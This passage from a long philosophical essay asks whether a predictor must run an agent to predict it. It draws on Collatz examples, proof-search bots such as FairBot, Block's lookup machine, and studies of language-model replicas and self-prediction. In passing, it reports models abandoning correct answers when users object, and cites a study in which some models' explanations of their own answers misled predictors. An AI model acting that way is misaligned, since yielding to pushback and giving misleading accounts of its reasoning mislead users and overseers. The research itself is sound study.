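The clock does not, as the Collatz agent shows. Starting from 27, the agent reaches 53 after 100 steps. If a predictor were running the agent's code, we could change the 53 to a nearby state, such as 54, by changing a single number in the predictor's memory. But the clock has only its input and its marks, and the agent reaches 54 after 100 steps only if it starts from 54 × 2¹⁰⁰. (Tripling a number and adding one never gives a multiple of 3, so the agent can only have reached 54 by halving 108, 108 by halving 216, and so on.) To change the 53 to 54,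 we would have to replace the clock's 27 with a 32-digit number.

Krumm and Müller give a more general proof. They run a universal machine T on the n-bit input that gives the longest output, which is N bits long. T's final configuration has N neighbors that each differ from it by one bit of output. The clock has fewer than 2^(n+3k) configurations within distance k of its own, where distance counts changes to the input and to the number of marks. If 2^(n+3k) is at most N, these configurations are too few to cover all of T's neighbors. Since N grows faster than any computable function of n, this condition can hold even when k is enormous.

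This proof measures closeness roughly by counting changed bits, but Krumm and Müller doubt that this is the best measure. Ordinary encryption gives one reason to agree with them. Many ciphers encode bits in blocks, so that changing one bit of the original changes about half the bits in the coded block. A machine that stored T's tape in long blocks of this kind could fail the test, even though it would simulate T just as plainly as the machine with a separate key for each cell.

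Krumm and Müller suggest that closeness might instead mean functional similarity, perhaps measured differently for each machine, and that category theory might help define it. They leave this for future work. The measure would have to be chosen carefully, because it could easily let the clock qualify again. This would happen automatically if two of the clock's configurations counted as close whenever the map took them to close configurations of T. The conjecture and its exact meaning therefore remain open. Clech (2026), in *Substantive Agency and Computational Non-Anticipability*, discusses computational sourcehood while developing a theory of free will, but notes that his criterion is not a refinement of the simulation preorder.

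We might also exclude the clock by considering what its states do. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), many philosophers think that an internal state often gets its meaning from its causal role in a larger system. On this view, something in the safe could be about John's wife if it played the role there that the thought of her plays in John, such as leading to the omelette. The clock's marks have no such role, because the clock behaves the same way whatever its input. A memory in code does have one, because the machine later decodes it and acts on it.

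Researchers in machine learning use a similar idea to test whether a neural network implements a given algorithm. They change part of the network's internal state and check whether this has the same effect as the corresponding change in the algorithm. But they need a map to determine which changes correspond. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, an unrestricted map can match any network perfectly to any algorithm. In the paper's experiments, the match was nearly perfect even for networks with random weights.

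The clock can pass a causal test in much the same way. If we replace its 27 with 54 × 2¹⁰⁰ after 100 marks, the map reports 54, and after the next mark it reports 27, which is what the agent would reach from 54. So even with a causal test, we still have to decide which maps are permitted. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* recommends deciding case by case. Linear maps may be a good choice if we have reason to think the network encodes the relevant features linearly. Otherwise, we may have to balance the map's accuracy against its complexity.

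### Two predictors of the Collatz agent

The re-executing predictor simulates the Collatz agent under any reasonable choice of maps, because its states include the agent's states and the map only has to discard the rest of the predictor's memory.

Suppose the look-up predictor's table lists the numbers from 1 to 1,000 in order, these are the only inputs the agent can receive, and the predictor goes down the table one row at a time. Given 27, it finds the answer in the 27th row, whereas the agent needs 111 steps. If checking a row counts as one step, the predictor passes through too few configurations to include all of the agent's, so no map could make its run a simulation of the agent's.

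Given 1,000, however, the predictor checks 1,000 rows, and the agent again needs only 111 steps. A sufficiently powerful map could work out the agent's states from the row number. The predictor fails the test only because the test covers every input. If it counted to 1,000 before searching the table, it would have enough steps for every number in the table, and it would pass if all computable maps were permitted. This is absurd, since adding a delay cannot turn a table into a copy of the agent. Structure-preserving maps are supposed to prevent such results.

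A predictor could also combine the two methods, answering from memory when it receives 27 and running the agent on every other number. It would compute the agent's function, but under the formal definition it would not simulate the agent, because it would take too few steps on 27. Almost any agent has some slow case that a predictor could memorize, so the formal versions of the conjecture must allow exceptions for a minority of inputs, as the informal version does. But with those exceptions, even a proof that the agent had computational sourcehood would not show whether the predictor had run the agent on the particular number it received.

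Each row of the table records a past run of the agent, so the agent once went through all 111 steps from 27. If the predictor carried out those runs itself, it ran a copy of the agent to build the table, even though it does not run one when it looks up an answer. Whether the predictor contains a copy therefore depends on whether we count building the table as part of the prediction, and the simulation preorder does not settle that.

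## Can a predictor prove what an agent will do without running it?

A proof-based predictor needs only the agent's source code, not the record of earlier runs that the look-up predictor needs. For some inputs, the code's output has a proof much shorter than the agent's run.

### Searching for a proof

*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) gives code for a simple proof search. The code goes through every string of characters up to a length limit k, in alphabetical order, and checks whether any is a valid proof of a given hypothesis. The proofs are written in a formal system such as Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. PA can express claims about programs because a whole number can encode a program or the complete record of a run.

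In Newcomb's problem, a predictor could use the search like this:

1. Form the hypothesis "this code, given n, outputs 'one box'".
2. Search for a proof of the hypothesis with at most k characters.
3. Fill the opaque box if the search succeeds, and leave it empty otherwise.

If PA is *sound*, meaning that it proves only true statements, this predictor never fills the box for a two-boxer. But it may leave the box empty for a one-boxer, because the shortest proof may be longer than k. Critch and colleagues give the example of a program that makes the same move whatever its input. The search fails even for this program when k is 10 characters, because no proof is that short, but it succeeds when k is a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages.

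Newcomb's problem doesn't determine what k should be. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* describes a similar limit, for agents that search for proofs about their own options, as "a magic constant in the code".

### Two proofs about the Collatz agent

We can prove in two lines what the Collatz agent will choose when its input is a power of two. The step count for 1 is 0, and the count for 2ᵏ⁺¹ is one more than the count for 2ᵏ, because the first step halves 2ᵏ⁺¹ to 2ᵏ. So the count for 2ᵏ is k, and given 2¹⁰⁰⁰ the agent takes one box. With an exponent of 10¹⁰⁰ instead of 1,000, the proof is hardly any longer, though no computer could carry out that many halvings.

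Other families of numbers have similar proofs. The numbers 5, 21, 85 and 341 all have the form (4ᵐ − 1)/3. Tripling such a number and adding one gives 4ᵐ, which is 2²ᵐ, so the count is 2m + 1. That is always odd, so the agent takes two boxes.

No comparable shortcut is evident for 27. The obvious proof begins "27 is odd, so 82 comes next" and "82 is even, so 41 comes next", and continues this way until it reaches 1 on line 111. This proof contains the agent's whole trace, so a read-out map of the kind Krumm and Müller describe would only have to pick out the number in each line and count the lines.

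Some proofs fall between these extremes. Any number of the form 4k + 3 reaches 9k + 8 in four steps, through 12k + 10, 6k + 5 and 18k + 16. A proof that establishes this rule can then skip the states between 27 and 62, and those between 31 and 71. Such a proof resembles the predictor that merges steps, but it skips more of them. Longer rules would skip even more states, but each would apply to fewer numbers.

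The numbers 82, 41 and 124, which come between 27 and 62, don't appear in such a proof, but they are easy to recover by substituting 6 for k in the proof of the rule. If we count them as contained in the proof, we might also say that the two-line proof contains all thousand halvings of 2¹⁰⁰⁰, since each is an instance of its second line. But a map that produced a thousand states from that one line would have to do the counting itself, much like the map that reads the Collatz agent's states from the clock. Someone who already knew the proof could also write it out in fewer than a thousand steps, too few to pass Krumm and Müller's test.

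### How long a proof has to be

If an agent's run ends, a complete record of the run can serve as a proof of the agent's output. Suppose the agent is a Turing machine that stops after N steps. By step t it may have written on t cells of its tape, so a full description of its state at that point may need about t symbols. Describing every state could therefore take about N² symbols. The reasoning that links each line to the next makes the proof longer, but the total length probably still grows no faster than some fixed power of N. For the Collatz agent on 27, the numbers never exceed 9,232, which has 14 binary digits, so all 112 numbers in the trace fit in 1,568 binary digits.

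This is an upper limit on the length of the shortest proof. As the powers of two show, the shortest proof can be far shorter than this limit, and no general rule gives how much shorter. We can therefore use the running time to estimate how long a proof might have to be, but not to determine whether a particular predictor's proof had to go through the run.

### What proof search cannot do

No method can correctly predict every program. Given any program P, we can write an agent that runs P and then takes one box. This agent takes one box if and only if P stops. A predictor that could always tell whether an agent takes one box would therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

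Rice's theorem extends this to other questions about what programs compute. For any property that the functions of some programs have and those of others lack, such as giving the output "one box" on input 27, no program can correctly decide for every program whether its function has that property.

These results depend on agents that may never act. If an agent is certain to choose a box eventually, the record of its run is a proof of its choice. A search with no limit on proof length will therefore find some proof, and the only difficulty is the time this takes.

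The Collatz agent might not always act. If some starting number led into a loop that never reached 1, writing out the loop would prove that the agent never takes a box. A predictor that ran the agent without watching for loops would run forever. If some starting number instead led to larger and larger numbers forever, the agent would never take a box, but there might be no proof of this in PA.

A search with a length limit can also fail on an agent that always acts. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti et al., 2026) describes a program called AntiBot. In a version for Newcomb's problem, AntiBot searches for a proof of at most k symbols that it will take one box. It takes both boxes if it finds such a proof and one box if it doesn't. A sound proof system cannot contain the proof, because AntiBot would find it and take both boxes, making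 its conclusion false. So AntiBot takes one box, but a predictor that uses the same system and limit cannot prove this and leaves the opaque box empty.

Like Lloyd's agent, AntiBot defies a prediction if it finds one. But a predictor with a much higher limit can predict AntiBot correctly by checking each string of up to k symbols and proving that it isn't the proof AntiBot is looking for. Agents can also cause trouble for a predictor by working out in advance what the predictor will do.

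### FairBot

Proofs can also predict agents that would be hard to predict by running them. The main examples come from the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players chooses whether to cooperate or defect. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, uses these payoffs, with the first player's listed first:

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
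|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| First player defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a version in which the players are programs that receive each other's source code before choosing.

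A program could run its opponent to see what it does, but if both programs do this, neither ever finishes, because each has to run the other running it. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, mentions that programs can avoid this by occasionally acting without simulating their opponent, so that the chain of simulations eventually ends. A program could instead cooperate only with an opponent whose code is identical to its own. This is safe, but adding a comment to one program's code is enough to make both defect.

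Barasz and colleagues propose a program called FairBot, which cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and defects otherwise. If PA is sound, no opponent can exploit FairBot by defecting while it cooperates. FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates and defects against one that always defects.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, a result that Barasz and colleagues credit to Vladimir Slepnev. This is hard to see because each cooperates only if there is a proof that the other cooperates, which seems to require a proof that the other finds a proof, and so on forever. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two would do, and all of them gave either the wrong answer or an invalid argument for the right one.

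### Why two FairBots cooperate

The result follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let □φ mean "PA proves φ". Löb's theorem is that if PA proves that □φ implies φ, then PA proves φ. PA can therefore prove this implication only for statements that it can also prove outright. This is surprising because the implication seems harmless for any φ.

Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. Barasz and colleagues argue as follows:

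1. From the programs' code, □A implies B, and □B implies A.
2. If PA proves "A and B", it also proves A and B separately. So □(A and B) implies "A and B".
3. PA can prove the implication in step 2, so by Löb's theorem PA proves "A and B".
4. A proof that each opponent cooperates therefore exists, and both FairBots cooperate.

The third step avoids the endless chain because the proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let φ be "both FairBots cooperate". A standard method in logic gives a sentence ψ that PA proves equivalent to "if PA proves ψ, then φ".

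Suppose that PA proves ψ. Then PA proves "if PA proves ψ, then φ". PA also proves that it proves ψ, because the proof can be checked within PA. From these two results, PA proves φ, so both FairBots cooperate. Therefore, if PA proves ψ, then φ is true. This statement is equivalent to ψ, so we have proved ψ. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA also proves ψ, and therefore φ.

This argument uses only one fact about each FairBot, that it cooperates if there is a proof that its opponent does, and doesn't describe either program's search for that proof. The two FairBots also don't need to run the same code to predict each other. Barasz and colleagues point out that the argument still works if the programs are written in different languages or even, under some conditions, use different formal systems.

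The outcome depends on which proof the programs look for. Critch and colleagues consider two programs that each cooperate unless they find a proof that the other will defect. They show that both programs defect if their limits on proof length are high enough. They also describe a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and they conclude that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates.

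Duclaux and colleagues prove that this answer is wrong when the length limit is high. A conditional counts as true when its first part is false, so any proof that the program defects leads to a proof of the conditional. The program would then find that proof and defect. By Löb's theorem, the system proves that the program defects. This argument does not depend on the opponent's code, so the program defects against everyone.

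### FairBot with a length limit

The original FairBot searches through proofs of any length, so against some opponents it would search forever. Critch defines a version that considers only proofs of at most k characters. Two such FairBots defect against each other if k is too small for any relevant proof, but Critch proves that they cooperate for every k above some threshold.

His proof uses a version of Löb's theorem for statements p(k) that depend on a number k. Suppose the system proves that, for every k, p(k) is true if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters. Suppose also that f(k) grows fast enough, which for an efficient proof system means faster than log k. Then the system proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. For the FairBots, p(k) is the statement that they cooperate, and f(k) is k.

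A proof that covers every k above the threshold has a fixed length. The logarithm comes from applying that proof to a particular k, which requires writing k down in about log k digits. The total length grows much more slowly than k and must eventually fit within the limit.

Critch's theorem does not give the value of the threshold, and Levine lists finding an explicit value as an open problem. Duclaux and colleagues have checked a version of the theorem with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, but their version does not give a value either.

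The bounded FairBot may fail to recognize that an opponent will cooperate with it. Duclaux and colleagues describe an opponent that searches for a proof that it is facing one particular program, defects if it finds one, and cooperates otherwise. FairBot is not that program, so the search fails and the opponent cooperates. We can see this at once, but FairBot has to prove, in at most k symbols, that a search through all proofs of up to k symbols fails.

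Whether such a proof exists depends on how many symbols a formal system needs to prove that none of its own proofs of up to n symbols ends in a contradiction. For any particular n, the system can prove this by checking every proof of up to that length. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that the number of symbols needed must grow at least as fast as some positive power of n, but according to Duclaux and colleagues, no one knows whether about n symbols are enough. So it is unknown whether FairBot cooperates with this opponent.

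### Is a proof an execution?

The simplest argument that a proof does not run the agent is that the predictor may never compute any of the agent's states. The proof for 2¹⁰⁰⁰ never halves 2¹⁰⁰⁰. If it did count as running the agent, it would presumably have run the agent on every power of two, even though it is only two lines long.

FairBot gives a stronger argument. When it plays another FairBot, it tests one string after another until it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates. A full record of the run would include that proof and every string tested before it, so the record would be longer than the proof, and the proof cannot contain it. Critch and colleagues also note that the proof does not depend on the order in which programs test strings. Programs that search in different orders have very different traces, but the same argument predicts what they will all do.

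Some proofs rely on symmetry alone, without describing any step of the agents' computation. Suppose the bounded FairBot plays against its mirror image, a program with the same limit that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Duclaux and colleagues use a proof system in which swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length. Each program's search therefore succeeds if and only if the other's does, so the two programs must act in opposite ways. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must defect while its mirror image cooperates.

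Duclaux and colleagues themselves used proofs to predict what programs would do. They proved the outcomes of 34 of the 36 possible pairings among eight programs, for all sufficiently high limits, and traced the other two to the open question about contradictions. They used proofs because completing the programs' searches would be impractical. It would be strange to say that they had run the programs.

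One could counter that a proof still depends on what the code outputs. Critch imagines two FairBots running on computers in separate rooms and printing their answers at the same time. What the second prints has no effect on the first. But the second cannot defect while the first cooperates, because the first cooperates only if it finds a proof that the second will cooperate.

This dependence is real, but it does not require execution. The proof for 2¹⁰⁰⁰ has the same dependence, since if the agent's code took two boxes for even counts, we could prove that it took two boxes. Soares might say that the predictor instantiates the algorithm, but the predictor can do so without going through the agent's steps. It is a separate question whether this is enough for *subjunctive dependence*, the relation between systems whose behavior depends on the same function because both compute it.

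The argument that proving what an agent will do runs the agent is much stronger when the proof goes line by line. Duclaux and colleagues call simulation and provability "two sides of the same coin", because a successful simulation is itself a proof of what the program does. The 111-line proof for 27 seems, in turn, to be a simulation. To check it, a predictor has to triple 27 and add one, then halve 82, and continue until it has done all the agent's arithmetic in the same order, so the proof is the agent's run in a different notation.

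But it matters what the predictor does with the proof. If it only reads the last line and trusts the rest, it does none of this arithmetic, just as the look-up predictor does none when it reads a row of its table. If it finds the proof by testing every string, it also writes out a vast number of false histories, including some in which the agent takes one box. Writing down a trace can't be enough to run an agent, because otherwise this predictor would also have run countless agents that do not exist. Checking the proof is a better candidate for running the agent, because the checker tests whether each state follows from the one before.

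A proof-based predictor probably runs the Collatz agent if it works through the 111-line proof for 27, but probably does not if it uses the two-line proof for 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Proofs that skip a few states at a time are intermediate cases and raise the same problem as coarse simulations.

Krumm and Müller's conjecture also applies to proof search, because a machine that finds any program's output by searching for a proof of it is a universal machine. If an agent had computational sourcehood, this machine would have to pass through the agent's states on most inputs, and short proofs like the one for 2¹⁰⁰⁰ would have to be exceptions. FairBot seems to be a counterexample, at least when it plays against itself, because a short proof predicts its choice without following its search. But Krumm and Müller exclude extremely wasteful programs, and FairBot is surely one of them, since it tests every string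 in alphabetical order.

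## Do coarse simulations and learned models count as copies?

A simulation can skip some of an agent's states, just as a proof can. When the input is 7, the Collatz predictor that merges each tripling with the next halving visits only 12 of the agent's 17 states. The first three it visits are (7, 0), (11, 2) and (17, 4).

Whether the predictor also computes the missing numbers depends on how someone programs the merged step. One program might triple 7, add one and halve the result, which briefly puts 22 in its memory without recording it as a state. But (3n + 1)/2 equals n + (n + 1)/2, so another program could add 7 and 4 to get 11 without computing 22. Both programs would record the same 12 states.

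Under Krumm and Müller's definition, a predictor with only 12 configurations does not simulate the agent, since no read-out map can produce 17 configurations from 12. But the agent does simulate the predictor if the agent's configuration records whether it has just tripled a number, because a read-out map can then ignore the five configurations that come right after a tripling.

### Which omissions matter

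A predictor can leave out a detail without losing accuracy if the states it no longer distinguishes always lead to the same act. For example, the agent's choice depends only on whether the step count is even, so a predictor could replace the count with a single bit that flips at every step. It would then treat (7, 0) and (7, 2) as the same state, but its predictions would not suffer because both states lead to the same acts whatever happens afterwards.

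Rounding the number is much riskier. If a predictor rounds 27 to 30, it counts 18 steps to reach 1 and predicts one box, but the agent takes 111 steps and chooses two. If it rounds 7 to 10, it counts 6 steps and gets the right answer by luck. Rounding may change the number only slightly, but it can change the last digit, which determines whether the agent triples or halves next.

It is harder to tell which details matter in a person. The exact temperature of the room probably makes no difference to most people's choice of boxes, but, like the broken pencil lead in Neal's example, it could matter to someone who is wavering. A predictor might have to run the detailed simulation many times to find out which details it could safely have left out.

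Dropping a detail that never affects the choice is also different from dropping part of the deliberation, but a predictor can do either and still be accurate. Suppose the Collatz agent counted its steps, counted them again as a check, and chose according to the second count. The two counts would always agree, so a predictor could skip one and never make a mistake, but it would leave out half of what the agent does to reach its decision. Similarly, someone might settle on one box within a minute and then spend an hour going over her reasons. A predictor that stopped after the first minute would be right about the box but would have simulated very little of her thinking.

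If running an agent means carrying out its algorithm, the predictor with the one-bit counter probably runs the Collatz agent, because it does the same work while keeping track of less. The predictor that merges steps seems close to running it too. A predictor that skips the check is better described as running a shorter algorithm that computes the same function.

### Block's machine

The designer of a coarse simulation starts with the agent's code and chooses what to omit. A learned behavioral model is trained on records of the agent's behavior, so it can contain the agent's inner steps only if training happened to recover them.

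Matching the behavior does not guarantee this. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block describes a machine that can hold an hour-long typed conversation as sensibly as a person. Its programmers first list every possible conversation of up to an hour in which at least one party's replies make sense. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second sentence. When the interrogator replies, the machine repeats the search with all three sentences, and so on.

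To make the replies convincing, the programmers might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. Block also lets them use a psychological or physiological theory of her to work out exactly what she would say. The machine would then predict Aunt Bertha perfectly for an hour, but Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster".

He compares the machine with a two-way radio, which also gives sensible replies without being intelligent. With a radio, the interrogator's questions reach someone at the other end, who thinks of the answers. The machine's programmers never receive the questions, and they finished their thinking before the conversation began. If they simulated Aunt Bertha in detail to work out her replies, they may have run her a great many times, but the machine does not run her again when it finds a reply.

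*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behavior, rather than the nature of its processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. The disagreement matters for what intelligence is, but on either view the machine finds Aunt Bertha's answers by searching a list, and presumably she does not.

Block imagines Martians who behave just as we do but have very different psychological mechanisms, and he thinks it would be chauvinist to deny that they are intelligent. A Martian who knew Aunt Bertha well might predict her by thinking hard, but in a way quite unlike hers. So a predictor can be intelligent and always right about a person without being another instance of that person.

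Nobody could build Block's lookup-table machine, because even if the interrogator had only 100 possible remarks at each of 30 turns, it would need 10⁶⁰ branches. A learned model that does well across so many possible conversations can't have stored them all, so it must compute its answers, though it may not do so the way the person does.

### Testing for the agent's inner steps

One test is to try the model on unfamiliar inputs. If someone fits a model to the Collatz agent's acts on the numbers from 1 to 1,000, we can test it on 1,001 to 2,000. A plain table would fail, but a model that merges steps would pass, as would one that computes the same function by an entirely different method. Passing therefore shows only that the model generalizes beyond its records.

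Another test is to change the agent's incentives. *Discovering Agents*, a post about research from DeepMind's alignment team and others, roughly defines agents as systems that would change their way of choosing if their actions had different effects. Its main example is a mouse that can go left or right to look for cheese. A model fitted to the mouse's behavior while the cheese was usually on the right might learn only that the mouse goes right. If we move the cheese to the left and the mouse knows it, the mouse will change direction, but the model's prediction may not change.

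We could run the same test in Newcomb's problem by putting $900,000 in the transparent box. A model that still predicted the person's choice correctly would have captured something about how they weigh money against risk. The test is no use for the Collatz agent, which ignores the payoffs and so would not count as an agent under that definition.

The most direct way to test whether a model follows an agent's inner steps is to change the model's internal variables. Suppose we suspect that a pattern of activity in a neural network represents the Collatz agent's current number. While the network is predicting what the agent does when given 7, we could replace the pattern for 11 with the pattern for 12. The agent needs 14 steps from 11 but only 9 from 12, so the total would change from 16 to 11. If the network follows the agent's steps, its prediction should change from one box to two. We still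 have to specify which patterns represent which numbers, and if we can choose these too freely, almost any system would pass, as the clock machine showed.

Merely reading a network's internal states may reveal much less. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Would this change your answer?* using language models, which are neural networks that predict text. One model, Google's Gemma-3-27B, misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

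Karvonen and colleagues gave a predictor, usually the language model Claude Opus 4.8, a conversation and a proposed edit to the prompt, and asked whether the edit would change a certain behavior in the target model. Some predictors could also use one of three tools that describe the target's internal activity, but none of the tools improved the predictions. The descriptions usually mentioned both the behavior and whatever the edit would change, but rarely connected them. When an edit did change the behavior, one tool's output explicitly stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

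The researchers did not let the predictor alter the prompt or the target's internal states, because it could then have approximated the experiment instead of predicting its result. This restriction sensibly separates predicting a network from running it. They concede that some results may be impossible to predict without running the experiment, so it is unclear how well any read-only predictor could have done.

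### Replicas of people

Researchers now also use language models to predict the behavior of particular people. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants also filled in surveys, including the General Social Survey, which covers subjects such as politics, religion and family. The researchers then gave a language model (Claude Opus 5.5 in the latest version of the study) information about each participant, leaving out the answers they wanted it to predict, and told it to imitate that person. Two weeks later, they asked participants the same questions again to measure how consistent their answers were.

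| Source of the answers | Agreement with participants' original answers |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Language model given demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Language model given the interview | 69.4% |
| Decision trees given demographic facts and other survey answers | 72.6% |
| Language model given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
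| Smaller language model, also trained on other participants | 75.2% |
| The participants themselves, two weeks later | 79.5% |

The replicas with the most information reached about 92% of people's own consistency, but the decision trees did almost as well. A decision tree sorts people by a series of questions about their other answers, much as Neal's predictor sorts them into groups, and nobody would call it a copy of a person's mind. Although the trees had the advantage of learning from other participants' answers to the same questions, their success shows that this level of accuracy does not require anything like a person's deliberation. The replicas' accuracy is therefore not, by itself, strong evidence that they reproduce something of how each person thinks.

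Replicas given the interview and survey answers matched the actual participant more often than they matched a simulation of no particular person, 73% of the time compared with 64%. Replicas given only demographic facts did the reverse, agreeing with the participant 61% of the time and with the generic simulation 75% of the time.

Other studies of replicas are more discouraging. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) compares people's personality scores with the scores that language models predicted from those people's writing. Many predictions stayed close to the population average or to the model's default predictions. Their average error could still be low, because most people are fairly near the average. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, but its success was also limited. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) describes a set of replicas that reached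 71.7% accuracy, or about 87.7% of people's own consistency, but reproduced only about half of the behavioral effects that researchers evaluated.

Even a replica that matched all of a person's survey answers would have passed only a narrow test. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) makes this point about an earlier version of Park and colleagues' study, which reported that replicas matched people's answers 85% as well as people matched their own when asked again. That figure measures how well recorded answers agree, not whether a close friend could tell the replica from the person in conversation or whether the two would stay alike over time.

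Park and colleagues' replicas did worst at predicting how participants played five economic games for real money, including a prisoner's dilemma. On a scale from 0 to 1, the replicas with the most information were off by 0.29 on average, compared with 0.27 for replicas given only demographic facts and 0.28 for predicting the average choice for everyone. When participants played again two weeks later, their choices differed from their earlier ones by only 0.21. On average, the replicas' choices were closer to the most profitable ones than people's were.

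The games had fixed stakes, so they did not directly test how the replicas would respond to changed incentives. But the results suggest that a model given two hours of someone's life story may predict her opinions well and still be poor at predicting how she weighs money against fairness. Newcomb's problem is also a choice about money, so a replica's accuracy on surveys may be a poor guide to how well it would predict her choice there.

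### Language models that predict themselves

Unlike any replica of a person, a language model asked about its own behavior already contains the mechanism that produces that behavior. If it predicted itself better than an equally informed outsider could, one explanation would be that it ran that mechanism to make the prediction.

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested whether a model can predict its own behavior better than another model can. They asked models about properties of hypothetical answers. For example, if a model would normally complete "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji", they asked it for the second character of its answer without letting it write out the answer first. They trained Meta's Llama 70B on many such questions about itself, and trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on the same kind of data about Llama. On new tasks, Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5%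 of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted itself better than Llama predicted it, by 49.4% to 36.6%, so the gap was not just a difference in ability.

Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behavior by training it on another model's answers, with no questions about itself in the training data. Its predictions of its own behavior matched its new behavior 35.4% of the time and its old behavior 21.7%. This is hard to explain if the model had only memorized facts about how it used to behave.

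Binder and colleagues suggest that the models may use "self-simulation", working out the answer internally and then extracting the property they were asked about. The models failed on questions about long outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. This fits the suggestion, because a model writes a story one piece at a time, with a separate pass through its network for each piece, and it can't run all those passes before giving a one-word prediction. But long outputs might be hard to predict by any method, and they did not test the mechanism.

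Even if the suggestion is right, the model would not repeat its ordinary run exactly. It can normally use all its layers to arrive at "Fuji". To answer "u" in a single pass, it has to arrive at "Fuji" early enough to leave some layers for extracting the letter. Self-simulation would therefore be at most a coarse simulation, though it would use parts of the agent's own network.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) accept that Binder and colleagues' result is consistent with self-simulation, but argue that simulating oneself differs from monitoring one's own internal states. Their objection concerns whether the models introspect. A model could rerun its own computation without representing that it was doing so.

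Other objections concern models' advantage in predicting themselves. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) notes that the models needed special training, and that general differences between two models might explain why one is worse at predicting the other. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes research in which models were better at predicting models similar to them, but had no extra advantage in predicting themselves. If so, a model similar enough to the agent should predict it about as well as the agent predicts itself.

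Later attempts to find the advantage have had mixed results. Binder and colleagues themselves found none when they tested predictions of whether Llama would change an answer under pressure. Llama was right about itself 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time. Karvonen and colleagues trained two smaller models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behavior and each other's. Each predictor learned from 23,944 examples, and the model predicting itself did no better than the other model. They note that another group had found an advantage with the same two models on a narrower task. They suggest that the effect may be fragile, or that models must learn a target's general habits before any private information can help.

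Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested 12 versions of models on nine kinds of behavior, such as abandoning a correct answer when a user objects. They asked each model how often it would do this in various situations and correlated its predictions with what it did, so that a perfect ranking-and-scaling of the situations would score 1 and no relation would score 0:

| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation |
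|---|---|
| The model's prediction about itself, from a description | 0.04 |
| The model's prediction about itself, from the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's prediction about "capable AI agents in general", from the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, from the same questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behavior | 0.53 |

The best predictor on this list works without querying the model. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the models contain a theory of how AI assistants behave, but little information about themselves in particular. Training a model on records of its own behavior improved some predictions but also changed that behavior, so its predictions partly described the model as it was before training.

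Recent evidence also suggests that models have some information about their own behavior. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) had 18 models answer questions, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explain their answers. Other models then predicted the original model's answer about a slightly different patient. The explanations removed 11–37% of the predictors' errors, depending on the model. Explanations from outside models that had given the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger. But 5–15% of the models' own explanations misled every predictor.

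The results may differ because Mayne and colleagues asked for the reasons behind a particular answer, while Blandfort and Pawar asked how often a model would do something. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favorable conditions, but is not universal or reliable. None of these results shows that a model predicts itself by running itself. The low scores also suggest that correct self-predictions are often right for reasons that would apply to other models too.

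### Does a model of a writer model her reasoning?

When a language model predicts what someone will write, it could be following her reasoning or only the surface of her text. Park and colleagues' experiments give some evidence that it doesn't follow only the surface. When the researchers replaced interview transcripts with bullet-point summaries that kept the facts but removed each person's way of speaking, accuracy on the General Social Survey fell only from 69.4% to 68.7%, so the predictions relied very little on style.

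The interviews stated the answers to about one in ten of the survey questions, so the model did not simply look up most of the answers. The interviews gave some basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. For example, if a participant mentioned being a full-time student, the model could infer that she probably had no job and therefore no supervisor at work.

The model is reasoning here, but not necessarily as the student would. It infers from her enrolment whether she has a supervisor, as a stranger might, while she already knows. Park and colleagues say they do not yet fully understand why richer information helps, and their tests compare answers, not the steps behind them. The replicas did poorly in the economic games, which gives some reason to doubt that they had captured how participants weigh up a choice.

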